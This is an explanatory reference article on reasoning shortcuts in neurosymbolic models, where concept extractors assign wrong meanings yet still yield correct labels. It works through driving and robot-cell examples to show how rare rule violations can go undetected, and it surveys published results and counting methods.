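# Reasoning shortcuts in neurosymbolic learning, and how they can hide rare violations

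## What a neurosymbolic model is, and what a reasoning shortcut is

Neurosymbolic learning is a branch of machine learning that combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. The network handles tasks that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as recognising a pedestrian in a photograph. The rules state requirements that people can write down, such as what a car must do when a pedestrian is present. Researchers have proposed such models for self-driving cars, robotics and medical diagnosis, where outputs must respect regulations and somebody may later have to explain them.

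These models are prone to a failure called a reasoning shortcut. The model answers its training examples correctly and its answers follow the rules, but the properties it recognises in the input do not match their names. For example, it may report a red light whenever a person stands in the road. A red light and a person both mean that the car must stop, so the answer is right and nothing in training corrects the error.

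### A model in two parts

The usual teaching example is a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset of driving scenes that *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) introduced. The full dataset has four classes of driving action and 21 categories of explanation, and an average image contains about eight pedestrians and twelve vehicles. The teaching version takes one dashcam image as input and outputs "stop" or "go". It connects the two through three yes-or-no concepts, which are named properties of the input that the rules refer to: green light, red light and pedestrian. Its only rule is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise it may go.

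A neurosymbolic model for this task has two parts. The concept extractor is a neural network that takes the image and outputs a probability for each concept. The inference layer takes those probabilities and derives the label from them by the rule. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the whole subject, give the example of an image for which the extractor outputs 0.9 for red light, 0.2 for pedestrian and 0.1 for green light. Suppose that the concepts are statistically independent given the image, as many of these models assume. Green light does not occur in the rule and drops out of the calculation, which leaves four combinations:

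| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The probability of "stop" is the sum of the first three rows, 0.92. Written generally, with x for the input, y for the label and c for a concept vector (one complete assignment of values to the concepts),

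p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c that yields y under the rules.

This form holds when the rules give each concept vector exactly one label, as they do here. If the rules allow several labels for a concept vector, the model also divides by a normalising constant.

Training adjusts the extractor to raise the logarithm of this probability for the correct label, averaged over the training set. Developers normally have only these labels. A driving log already records that the car stopped, but someone has to be paid to mark every pedestrian and traffic light. The concepts therefore go unsupervised, and training can settle on any concept values that produce the correct labels.

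The table shows how little that constrains the concepts. If the first two numbers are swapped, so that the extractor outputs 0.2 for red light and 0.9 for pedestrian, the probability of "stop" is still 0.92 and the training loss is the same. For an image labelled "stop", the loss is at its minimum whenever all the probability lies in the first three rows, in any proportion. An image labelled "go" is more informative, since it rules out both a pedestrian and a red light. The labels carry no information about green lights. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) proved the general result for DeepProbLog, a widely used neurosymbolic system. They showed that the likelihood is at its maximum exactly when, for every training example, the predicted concepts satisfy the rules with the correct label filled in. The true concepts meet this condition, but often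 others do too.

### Four ways of applying the rules

Most research on shortcuts concerns four families of model, which differ in how the rules enter the calculation.

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), the best-known probabilistic predictor, extends an existing logic programming language by letting neural networks supply the probabilities of its basic facts. It computes the sum above exactly. The number of concept vectors doubles with each added yes-or-no concept, so the system first compiles the rules into a compact circuit that makes the sum manageable. It gives probability zero to any label that contradicts the rules.

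The Semantic Loss turns the rules into a penalty during training. One network outputs both the concepts and the label, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the same sum. For the image above, the penalty is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. After training, the network predicts the label directly, without using the rules. Prediction therefore takes little compute, but the output is not guaranteed to obey the rules.

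Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and they replace "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic on those degrees. In the default version, "red light or pedestrian" has the degree 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2, which again happens to be 0.92. Training raises the degree to which the predictions satisfy the rules. At prediction time the model takes the most probable concept vector and picks the label that fits it best.

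Abductive Learning works backwards from the label to the concepts. Suppose an image is labelled "stop", but the extractor found neither a red light nor a pedestrian. The method searches for the concept vector closest to the extractor's prediction that would have yielded "stop", then trains the extractor on this vector as if it were a human annotation. If closeness means changing as few concepts as possible, adding a red light and adding a pedestrian are equally good corrections.

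These designs differ in speed, in how easily training gets stuck, and in what they guarantee about the output, but in all four the red-light value and the pedestrian value can be swapped without changing the result. This is because the symmetry is in the rule, and all four methods compute with that rule. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, therefore describe shortcuts as chiefly a property of the rules. They tested this claim on three of the families, leaving out Abductive Learning. For each family, they trained models from different random starting points until 30 had reached a likelihood of at least 0.95, then counted how many had learned a shortcut. When the task was to say whether the number of ones among three bits is odd, all the models had learned one. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, the share was 96.7%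 for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. The training data contained every possible combination of concepts, so missing data cannot explain the result.

However, the extractor in those runs could combine information from all the concepts at once. When the same researchers forced it to treat each concept separately, the share of shortcuts fell to zero on both tasks.

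### Correct labels from wrong concepts

Informally, a reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of meanings to concepts that still gives the correct label on all the training data. Formally, it is an unintended optimum of the training objective, a definition that makes it possible to count the shortcuts a task permits. This excludes ordinary recognition errors. If a network misses a pedestrian in the fog and lets the car drive on, its output disagrees with the label, and more data or longer training can reduce such mistakes. The training objective can't correct a shortcut, because the shortcut already achieves the objective's best value.

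Digit addition is a simple example of this. The model sees two images of handwritten digits and has to give their sum. The concepts are the two digits, and the rule is ordinary addition. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues use a training set of two examples. Images of a 4 and a 5 are labeled 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 are labeled 5. The extractor, which reads each image separately, can learn to read every digit correctly. But it can also get both sums right while misreading all four digits, if it reads the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4. Ten ordered pairs of digits sum to 9 and six sum to 5, so sixty different readings fit the two examples, and only one of them is intended.

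A larger training set would help here. An example that added a 4 to a 2 would be enough to exclude the wrong reading just given, under which the sum would be 7. But a large training set can still allow a shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained models on thousands of digit images that covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight made of even digits and eight of odd ones. On the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and runs here from 0 to 100, the Semantic Loss model scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits, and Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 and 0.3. Processing each digit separately, as these extractors did, is therefore not enough when the data leave out most combinations. If an extractor processes both images together, even the complete set of pairs is not enough, because the extractor can report the two digits in the wrong order and still get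 every sum right.

Earlier experiments had found the same behaviour but not named it. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), the extended account of DeepProbLog, describes two examples. In one task, the network saw three digit images, the third being the sum of the first two. The training data gave no numbers, only the information that the addition was correct. The network quickly learned to read every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. In the other task, the input was a picture of two coins with the label "same" or "different", and two networks had to learn which side of each coin was up. Swapping heads and tails throughout fits the labels equally well, and so does swapping which coin each network reads, so there are four equally good solutions. Out of 100 runs without concept labels, 56 found no solution, 11 found the expected one and 33 found one of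 the other three. The expected solution came up in a quarter of the successful runs, the same share as if one of the four had been picked at random each time.

In the driving task, an extractor that classifies every pedestrian as a red light is a shortcut. The model still gives "stop" when a scene contains a pedestrian, a red light or both, and "go" when it contains neither. Its labels match those of a correct model on every possible scene, so collecting more scenes of the same kind cannot separate the two models.

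The full BDD-OIA dataset, with all four actions and 21 concepts, provides less clear evidence for the same conclusion. When Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on action labels alone, it scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Part of the concept error must be plain misrecognition, since the action score was also far from perfect. But misrecognition cannot explain all of it, because training the extractor on concept labels instead raised the concept score to 60.3, while the action score fell to 64.8. The images evidently contained enough information to predict the concepts much better, and training on actions alone did not extract it. For some actions, the model trained only on action labels mapped every true combination of concepts to a single predicted one.

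### What survives and what does not

A model with a shortcut can still label data like its training data as accurately as a correct model. If its architecture applies the rules at prediction time, its output also complies with them. Marconato and colleagues conclude in the overview that somebody who wants only accurate and rule-abiding predictions need not worry about shortcuts. This is true in a limited sense, because the output is only guaranteed to comply with the rules as applied to the concepts the model extracts. Whether it also complies with the rules as applied to the actual street depends on the extractor. On familiar data, the output of a model with a shortcut happens to do both.

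A reasoning shortcut can make a model's explanations wrong. When the model with the driving shortcut stops for a person on a crossing, its explanation cites a red light that isn't in the picture. An engineer who looked only at the decision would find nothing wrong. The extractor's confidence isn't much help either, because Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) found in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* that standard neurosymbolic models predict the affected concepts with high confidence.

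Reasoning shortcuts do more serious damage when someone reuses the concepts under different rules, and such reuse is one of the main reasons for having named concepts. The standard example is an autonomous ambulance. Its designers take the extractor from the car and add a rule that the vehicle may drive through a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. During an emergency call, a pedestrian is crossing, but the extractor outputs a red light and no pedestrian, as it always has in such scenes. The rule is sound and the inference layer applies it correctly, so the ambulance drives on. The extractor behaves as it did when it earned a perfect score on the original task. This is a thought experiment, not a reported accident, but it requires only that someone reuse a component with good test results.

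Training on a sequence of tasks can do similar harm. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues describe a model that must predict whether two objects have the same colour. The first task contains only grey and red objects, and the second only green and blue ones. The model can solve both with two colour concepts instead of four, for example by treating green as grey and blue as red. It then fails when a later task pairs a green object with a grey one.

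Reasoning shortcuts also affect formal verification, and this may be their most awkward consequence for a safety case. Verification tools translate a trained network into a logical formula and check it against a specification, for example that the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. In neurosymbolic verification, a trained extractor determines what counts as a "pedestrian" in that specification. If the extractor's pedestrian concept responds to red lights, a valid proof shows that the vehicle stops at red lights, not that it stops for pedestrians.

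### How it differs from an ordinary shortcut

Researchers have long known of another kind of shortcut, in which a network relies on an irrelevant input feature that happens to correlate with the label. Examples include watermarks on photographs, the background behind an object and text printed on X-ray scans. The network mislabels inputs when the correlation no longer holds, so testing it on such data would expose the problem.

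A network with a reasoning shortcut may detect the right thing but match it to the wrong name in the rules. In the driving example, the extractor can locate the pedestrian correctly but label it "red light". Biased data can cause this mismatch, as the training set of 16 digit pairs did, but the three-bit task shows that it also happens with complete data. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues connect this with the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols come to stand for things in the world. Stevan Harnad, who posed that problem in 1990, distinguished telling things apart from identifying what they are. A model with a reasoning shortcut can tell things apart well enough for its task without identifying what they are. The phrase "reasoning shortcut" also has an older use in research on question answering, where it refers to a different failure, in which a language model reaches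 an answer by matching keywords instead of combining several facts.

### History

The overview dates the first observations to 2018 and the original DeepProbLog system, but the 2018 paper reports no such failure, and the clear descriptions are from 2019. SATNet, a network layer that learns logical rules from examples, had a related problem. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and Lipson, 2023; first released in 2020) showed that its accuracy on Sudoku puzzles given as images was 0% without labels for the individual digits. This failure was cruder than a shortcut because the answers were wrong too. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, then restored full accuracy by adding a stage of pre-training. The general view was still that good rules produce good concepts and that exceptions were, in the words of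 Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), "learning artifacts". Their paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, disputed that view and gave a first count of the possible shortcuts. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues had introduced the term in its present sense a month earlier, in February 2023, in their work on continual learning. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues published the formal definition and first systematic analysis later that year. The overview, by Marconato and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026, and the preprint was revised that August. In other formal work, *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and treats the search for them as a constraint satisfaction problem. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate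 Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) separates models that satisfy the rules trivially, like the network that read every digit as 0, from models that settle on a complete but unintended interpretation, like the ones that took heads for tails.

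## How a rare violation comes to be read as normal

People and machines in a well-run factory seldom break the safety rules, so a model trained on the factory's records gets few or no examples of violations, which are inputs whose true concepts break a given rule. Whether the model detects a violation depends on which concepts its extractor assigns to a situation that training hardly covered. An example with two concepts is small enough to work through completely.

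Suppose a camera films a robot cell, an enclosed area where a robot arm works behind a movable guard. The model has two yes-or-no concepts, M for "arm moving" and G for "guard closed". Its only rule is M → G, which means that if the arm is moving, the guard must be closed. The model outputs "normal" when the rule holds and "violation" when it does not.

| Arm moving (M) | Guard closed (G) | Label |
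|---|---|---|
| no | no | normal |
| no | yes | normal |
| yes | yes | normal |
| yes | no | violation |

### Counting the readings that fit the labels

A concept remapping is a function from the true concept values to the values the model predicts. The intended remapping leaves every value unchanged. The coverage is the set of true combinations of concept values that occur in the training data. A remapping fits the data if it leads to the correct label for every combination in the coverage.

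The counts below are this reference's own calculation, not a published result. They follow the definitions in the overview by Marconato and colleagues and share its simplifying assumptions that the image always reveals the true concepts and that the extractor can learn any function its design permits. The calculation also assumes that the extractor assigns the same concepts to all images of the same combination.

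Suppose that one network reads both concepts jointly, and that the training data contain all three normal combinations but no violation. To fit the data, the network must read each normal combination as one of the three that the rule labels normal, which can happen in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways. The violation does not occur in the data, so the network may read it as any of the four combinations, and 27 × 4 = 108 remappings fit the data. Of these, 81 read the violation as a normal combination and only 27 read it as a violation.

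Four of the 108 remappings get all three normal combinations right, but three of those four still treat a moving arm behind an open guard as a permitted combination. More generally, Marconato and colleagues explain in the overview that a model can get every concept right on data like its training data and still misread other combinations. The figure of 81 out of 108 is a share of the possible remappings, not the probability of a bad outcome, because training may not reach all of them equally often.

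One labelled violation forces the model to read the violation correctly, because only one combination yields the label "violation". This leaves only the 27 readings of the normal combinations. All 27 flag the violation, but 26 are still shortcuts. The model might, for example, read a still arm behind an open guard as a moving arm behind a closed one. It would still flag violations, but its descriptions of normal scenes would be unreliable.

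"One" here means one combination, not one photograph. A large network can memorise one picture and misread the next picture of the same situation, which breaks the assumption that it reads them alike. A real project needs enough varied examples of violations to make that assumption reasonable.

With separate processing, one network predicts M from the part of the image that shows the arm, and another predicts G from the part that shows the guard. Each network can then behave in only four ways: its output can be always correct, always inverted, always yes or always no. Of the 16 possible pairs of behaviours, eight fit training data that contains no violations.

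| | Arm | Guard | How the violation appears | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | moving, open | yes |
| 2 | correct | always "closed" | moving, closed | no |
| 3 | always "still" | correct | still, open | no |
| 4 | always "still" | inverted | still, closed | no |
| 5 | always "still" | always "open" | still, open | no |
| 6 | always "still" | always "closed" | still, closed | no |
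| 7 | always "moving" | always "closed" | moving, closed | no |
| 8 | inverted | always "closed" | still, closed | no |

Only the intended remapping, in row 1, flags the violation. In every other row, the model either never predicts a moving arm or never predicts an open guard, and an alarm requires both. A single labelled violation rules out all seven shortcuts and leaves only the intended remapping.

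Separate processing is therefore not enough to prevent the error, since seven of the eight remaining remappings miss the violation. It helps when each network reads its own part correctly on the normal images. Those images include moving arms and open guards, though never together, so the two networks will also read the violation correctly. A joint network that reads all the normal images correctly may still misread the violation.

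A model of this kind can miss a violation for four reasons. The training data may contain no violations. The model may satisfy the rule trivially, by never reporting that the "if" part holds. It may confuse two violations that raise the same alarm. Or violations may be so rare in the data that ignoring them barely increases the training loss. In this last case the model fails to fit the data, and adding more violations or weighting them more heavily can help. The other three are reasoning shortcuts, which more data of the same kind does not fix.

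### No violation in the training data

If every training image is labeled "normal", a model that answers "normal" to everything, called the all-normal solution, makes no mistakes. Adding a million normal images would still leave 108 joint remappings and eight separate ones, because none of those images would show the arm moving while the guard is open. The rule doesn't help either, because it specifies what follows from a moving arm and an open guard but not what either looks like.

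A developer can accidentally train a model on data that contains no violations. If one image in 10,000 shows a violation, a random sample of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none (0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37). A test set of the same size from the same camera has the same chance of containing none, and the model can then get a perfect score without being tested on a violation.

The experimental evidence comes from a related kind of model. In *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) found that detection fell to chance when they trained on normal samples only. Their models had concept labels and learned how to evaluate the rule, whereas the robot-cell model has a fixed rule and must learn the concepts. For a model trained on output labels alone, the argument so far rests on theoretical counts like the one above.

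### A rule satisfied emptily

An implication is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. When the "if" part is false, the implication holds vacuously, whether or not the "then" part is true. Ascárate and colleagues regard this as an advantage for anomaly detection. A rule about moving arms produces no alarm while the arm is still, so it does not react to scenes it was never meant for. But a model can also satisfy the rule by never reporting a moving arm. Rows 3 to 6 of the table are of this kind, so no scene can trigger an alarm under them.

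Training can push a model in this direction when developers use the rule as a penalty. *NASP-T* (2025), a system that classifies aviation safety reports, has a penalty with a simple form. For a rule "if a then b", such as "if there was an engine failure, there was an emergency landing", the penalty is max(0, p(a) − p(b)), where p(a) and p(b) are the predicted probabilities of the two parts. The system multiplies this by a weight for how reliable the rule is. Applied to the robot cell, and without the weight, the penalty is

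max(0, p(M) − p(G)).

Suppose the camera shows a moving arm behind a closed guard, and the half-trained extractor outputs 0.9 for "moving" and 0.2 for "closed". The penalty is 0.7. Training can remove it by correctly raising the probability of "closed" to 0.9 or by wrongly lowering the probability of "moving" to 0.2, and the penalty falls equally fast either way. If the probability of "moving" is zero for every image, the penalty is also zero for every image. NASP-T also trains on labelled reports, whose labels counteract any tendency to suppress the "if" part, but a model without labels for its "if" part lacks this correction.

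The problem is worse if the unlabelled data contain an unnoticed violation, because a correct reading of that image, with p(M) = 1 and p(G) = 0, receives the largest possible penalty. A developer who imposes the rule on an unchecked log therefore trains the model to misread any violations it contains. This follows from the formula and doesn't depend on how well the network learns.

In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated empty satisfaction with handwritten digits. They removed the labels from all images of a 6 and gave the network a rule instead: if an image turned by 180 degrees is a 9, then the original is a 6. They then measured how often each half of the rule caused it to be satisfied on images of a 6.

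| Training method | Overall accuracy | Turned image is "not a 9" | Original is "a 6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 88.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic Loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.8% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

With the Semantic Loss, the network satisfied the rule on 97.0% of the sixes but recognised none of them. It had learned from the rule to avoid answering "9" for an upside-down 6. Overall accuracy barely reflects this failure, because sixes make up only about a tenth of the digits and a network can score close to 90% without ever answering "6". The network did learn the digit with Li and colleagues' own method, which tracks which half of the rule each example satisfies.

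Akihiro Takemura and Katsumi Inoue found the same failure in a similar experiment for *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, with 10,000 training examples and ten runs per method. The Semantic Loss satisfied the "not a 9" half on 100% of the sixes and DeepProbLog on 93.7%, but neither recognised a single 6. Unlike in the earlier experiment, Li and colleagues' method also recognised none. DeepStochLog, a system based on probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7% of the sixes, and Takemura and Inoue's own method recognised 92.3%.

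Empty satisfaction has therefore been observed in trained networks. Neither experiment included real violations, so it is an inference that a detector would miss them. The inference is short, because an alarm that requires a moving arm cannot sound if the model never reports one. The model can no longer take this shortcut once the training data contain labelled violations and it fits them, because it can only derive the label "violation" from a moving arm and an open guard.

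### Two violations behind one alarm

Suppose the robot cell has a second rule, that nobody may be inside while the arm is moving, and a third concept, "person inside". Breaking either rule triggers the same alarm. An extractor that reports every person inside as an open guard raises the alarm in exactly the right scenes. This error has no effect on the loss, even if both kinds of violation are common and correctly labelled in the training data.

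Then the factory introduces a set-up mode, in which technicians may run the arm with the guard open as long as nobody is inside the cell. The engineers suspend the guard rule for this mode but keep the rule about people. The faulty extractor labels a person inside the cell as an open guard, which is now permitted, so the alarm does not sound.

If the training data contained every combination, processing the parts of the image separately would prevent this particular confusion, because a network that receives only the guard's part gets no information about the person. This is feasible when the camera is fixed and the guard is always in the same place. Street scenes are harder to divide because pedestrians and traffic lights can appear almost anywhere in the picture.

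The driving version of this failure, the ambulance that may pass red lights, began as a thought experiment. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) turned it into a test in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. They generated artificial 3D street scenes with the same concepts as BDD-OIA, trained models under the ordinary traffic rules and then evaluated them under the ambulance's rules. Average F1 scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) across the driving actions and ten training runs fell from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepProbLog and from 0.82 to 0.72 for Logic Tensor Networks. Their concept scores were only 0.49 and 0.46 even under the ordinary rules.

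This is direct evidence that changing the rules exposes poor concepts, but it doesn't isolate the confusion of one violation with another. The models already made ordinary errors under the old rules, and the score covers all the driving actions instead of counting the pedestrians that a model overlooked. An ordinary neural network with no rule layer dropped further, from 0.93 to 0.47. Experiments therefore support the route at the level of overall performance, but the specific case of a person mistaken for an open guard is still inferred from the symmetry of the rules.

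The harm a confusion does depends on which rules may later change. Marconato and colleagues point out in the overview that current remedies implicitly treat all shortcuts as equally serious, although confusing red lights with pedestrians is often worse than confusing them with stop signs. In the robot cell, mixing up two latches on the same guard might never matter, but mixing up a latch and a person could matter on the first day of a new operating mode.

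### Violations too rare to affect the loss

Now suppose that the training data do contain labelled violations, one in every 10,000 images. The all-normal solution is no longer perfect, but it is 99.99% accurate. Its training loss is also very small. The best that a model can do without telling the images apart is to give every one of them a probability of 0.0001 of being a violation. Its average loss is then

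−(0.0001 × ln 0.0001 + 0.9999 × ln 0.9999) ≈ 0.0009 + 0.0001 = 0.001 nats per example,

where a nat is the unit of the loss when the logarithm is the natural one. A perfect model has a loss of zero. Everything that training can gain by learning to detect violations is therefore worth about 0.001 nats per example. A model that detects every violation, but assigns only 99.9% probability to "normal" on the ordinary images, loses the same amount. Training gains as much from becoming slightly more confident about ordinary images as from learning the one distinction the model exists to make.

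When a violation comes up, the all-normal model has a loss of ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, which produces a strong correction. But with random batches of 64 images, only about one batch in 157 contains a violation, and all the other updates reinforce the answer "normal". If training stops early, or if other terms in the loss are large by comparison, the model may never move far from the all-normal solution.

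Unfortunately, the rare label is also the more informative one, because "violation" is compatible with only one combination of arm and guard, while "normal" is compatible with three. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues discuss the same tension in a task from Efthymia Tsamoura and colleagues (2025), where the label is the larger of two handwritten digits. A label of 0 means that both digits are 0, so the model can learn that digit directly from it. But if the digits are drawn evenly, only one pair in 100 has the label 0, while 19 have the label 9, and the model learns to recognise the 9 more easily. The rule and the frequencies together determine which concepts the model learns well.

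Unlike a model with a true shortcut, which predicts every training label correctly, the all-normal model gets the training violations wrong. A developer can see this failure by checking those examples separately instead of looking at the average. Collecting more violations or giving each one a larger weight in the loss strengthens the training signal. With a weight of 9,999, violations count for as much in total as normal images, and the best guess that ignores the image then has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per unit of weight, instead of 0.001. Weighting can't help when the data contain no violations, and it can't separate two violations that share an alarm.

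The argument that a model can come to read rare violations as normal in this way rests so far on arithmetic. None of the neurosymbolic experiments described here varied the share of violations in the training data to test when a model settles on the all-normal solution, or how much weight it takes to move the model away from that solution.

### Permitted behaviour flagged as a violation

A model can also make the opposite error and raise the alarm for something unusual but allowed. In the robot cell, the guard might be open only during a weekly cleaning, with the arm switched off. Suppose the training data include no cleaning and no violations, only closed guards with the arm moving or still. Counted the same way, 144 joint remappings fit these data, and 36 of them flag the cleaning as a violation. If the model processes the guard and the arm separately, ten remappings fit, and two of them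 flag the cleaning. One of those two inverts the arm's state, so it raises the alarm during cleaning but not during a real violation. Adding labelled images of the cleaning to the training data rules out every remapping that flags it.

Detectors that rely only on frequency are prone to this error by design. *Neuro-Symbolic Process Anomaly Detection* (Gaikwad, van der Aalst and Park, 2026) studies it in business processes, where each case leaves a trace, a recorded sequence of steps. The usual detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each trace and then reconstructs it. The detector flags a trace as an anomaly if the reconstruction error is above a threshold. Rare traces are hard to reconstruct whether or not they break any rule, so the detector flags legitimate ones as well.

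To tell the two apart, Gaikwad and colleagues search the log for rules whose "if" part seldom occurs but is almost always followed by the "then" part. In a log about research papers, for example, the step "Develop Method" must eventually lead to "Final Decision". A person who knows the process selects the relevant rules, and further training with Logic Tensor Networks teaches the autoencoder to reconstruct rare traces that obey them. They report better F1 scores with as few as ten such traces, on real and synthetic logs to which they had added artificial anomalies. How much the scores improved depended heavily on which rule they chose.

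Rules taken from data can also cause the error they are meant to correct. Ascárate and colleagues warn that such rules may encode accidental correlations, especially in biased datasets, and raise the anomaly score of legitimate cases that are underrepresented in the data. If the arm in the robot cell has only ever moved during the day shift, a search of the log could produce the rule "if the arm is moving, it is daytime". A model using this rule would report the first night shift as a violation, even if all its concepts were correct.

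## Checking a rule set for shortcuts before training

The robot cell has two yes-or-no concepts, so its remappings fit in a table. A driving task with 20 such concepts has more than a million combinations of values, and nobody can list the possible remappings by hand. Software can do much of this work before training, because it needs only the rules, the coverage and a description of what the extractor can compute.

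### Counting the remappings that fit

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues gave the count in general form. Write g for a true combination of concept values, β for the function by which the rules turn a combination into a label, and α for a concept remapping, so that the model reads g as α(g). The number of remappings that fit the training data is

Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the coverage], summed over every α in A.

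Here A is the set of remappings the extractor can learn, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The condition compares the correct label, β(g), with the label the model derives from its own reading, β(α(g)). The intended remapping always meets this condition, so the number of shortcuts is the count minus one.

The formula covers deterministic remappings, in which the model assigns the same concepts to every image of a given combination. It shares the other assumptions of the robot-cell count and requires the rules to give each combination exactly one label.

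The result depends on the rules, the coverage, the extractor's architecture and the training objective, but not on the number of training images. The rules determine β, the coverage determines which combinations to check, and the architecture determines A. The objective determines which remappings count, because a remapping counts only if it reaches the objective's best value.

The "exclusive or" (XOR) task shows how the count works. The model receives two images, each of a 0 or a 1, and must predict whether the digits are the same or different. If all four combinations occur in training, a network that processes both images jointly can map each combination to either of the two with the same label, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 remappings. A network that processes the images separately can read each digit correctly, invert it, always output 0 or always output 1. A constant output fails because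 the predicted label no longer depends on that image. Inverting only one digit makes every label wrong. Two remappings remain, one with both digits correct and one with both inverted, and more image pairs cannot exclude the inverted one.

Small changes to the task show the influence of each factor. These counts apply the formula directly and are not published figures.

| Version of the task | Joint processing | Separate processing |
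|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 2 |
| The label is the number of ones | 4 | 1 |
| No training pair contains two ones | 32 | 2 |
| The objective also penalises reading two different combinations alike | 4 | 2 |

Asking for the number of ones removes every shortcut under separate processing, because a sum of 0 or 2 reveals both digits. Leaving the pair of two ones out of training doubles the count for a joint network, which may then read that pair as any pair of digits. The omission makes no difference under separate processing, because the training data still contain both values of each digit.

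### When only the intended remapping remains

A model can split its probability between several readings. It could read two zeros as "0, 0" with probability 0.7 and as "1, 1" with probability 0.3, and the label would be "same" either way. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues proved that any such mixture of fitting remappings is also optimal, so two fitting remappings imply infinitely many optimal solutions, although an extractor with the independence assumption cannot express all of them. For probabilistic models such as DeepProbLog, they also proved a converse under the assumptions above, that every optimal solution is a mixture of deterministic remappings that fit. If only one remapping fits, a model that reaches the optimum therefore has the correct concepts. The converse can fail when the rules allow several labels for one combination.

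Samuele Bortolotti and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extended this result to models that learn their inference layer. Their version needs a further condition, called extremality. Roughly, if a model splits its probability between two concept vectors that lead to different labels, it must be less certain of its label than it would be using whichever vector alone gives more certainty. Probabilistic logic meets this condition. For example, putting half the probability on a "stop" vector and half on a "go" vector gives each label a probability of 0.5.

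Some fuzzy logics do not meet this condition. In Łukasiewicz logic, the degree of truth of "red light or pedestrian" is the sum of the two degrees, capped at 1. If an extractor outputs 0.5 for both concepts, it leaves open whether either is present, yet "stop" comes out as completely true. The model could fit every "stop" image this way without identifying what is in it. The default version of Logic Tensor Networks gives 0.75 in the same case, so training can still improve the fit by moving at least one output towards 1.

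### How far concept error can exceed label error

The results so far describe a model that has reached the exact optimum. Real models only come close, and a small label error does not in general guarantee a small concept error. If an extractor identifies a red light as a pedestrian with probability 1, the label loss is still zero, but the concept loss is infinite. This is because the concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the extractor gives to the true concepts, which here is zero.

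In *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Yang and colleagues (2024) related this gap to the sample size, the range of functions the network can learn and the complexity of the rules, which reflects how many concept vectors remain possible once the label is known. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues treat the negative part of this work as an impossibility result, because the label error alone puts no limit on the concept error.

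Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, enumerated all 1,048,576 possible concept vectors for the 20 independent concepts in the BDD-OIA driving rules. The label "stop, no turns" fits 812,250 of them, and even the most informative label fits 294.

Other results identify tasks where the labels are enough. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Hao-Yuan He and Ming Li, 2025) translates a task into a constraint satisfaction problem, in which the unknowns are the meanings of the concepts and the constraints come from the rules. The task is learnable if this problem has exactly one solution. If it has several, the expected error grows with the disagreement among them.

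*On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) gives a condition that is easier to check by hand. It applies when one network reads k inputs of the same kind, such as k digits. The rules are k-unambiguous if k copies of one value never have the same label as k copies of a different value. Adding two digits meets the condition, since 3 + 3 and 4 + 4, for example, have different sums. XOR does not, because two zeros and two ones both have the label "same". The three-bit task from the first section meets it, because three zeros contain an even number of ones and three ones contain an odd number. This agrees with the experiment in which processing the bits separately eliminated the shortcuts, provided that the same network read each bit.

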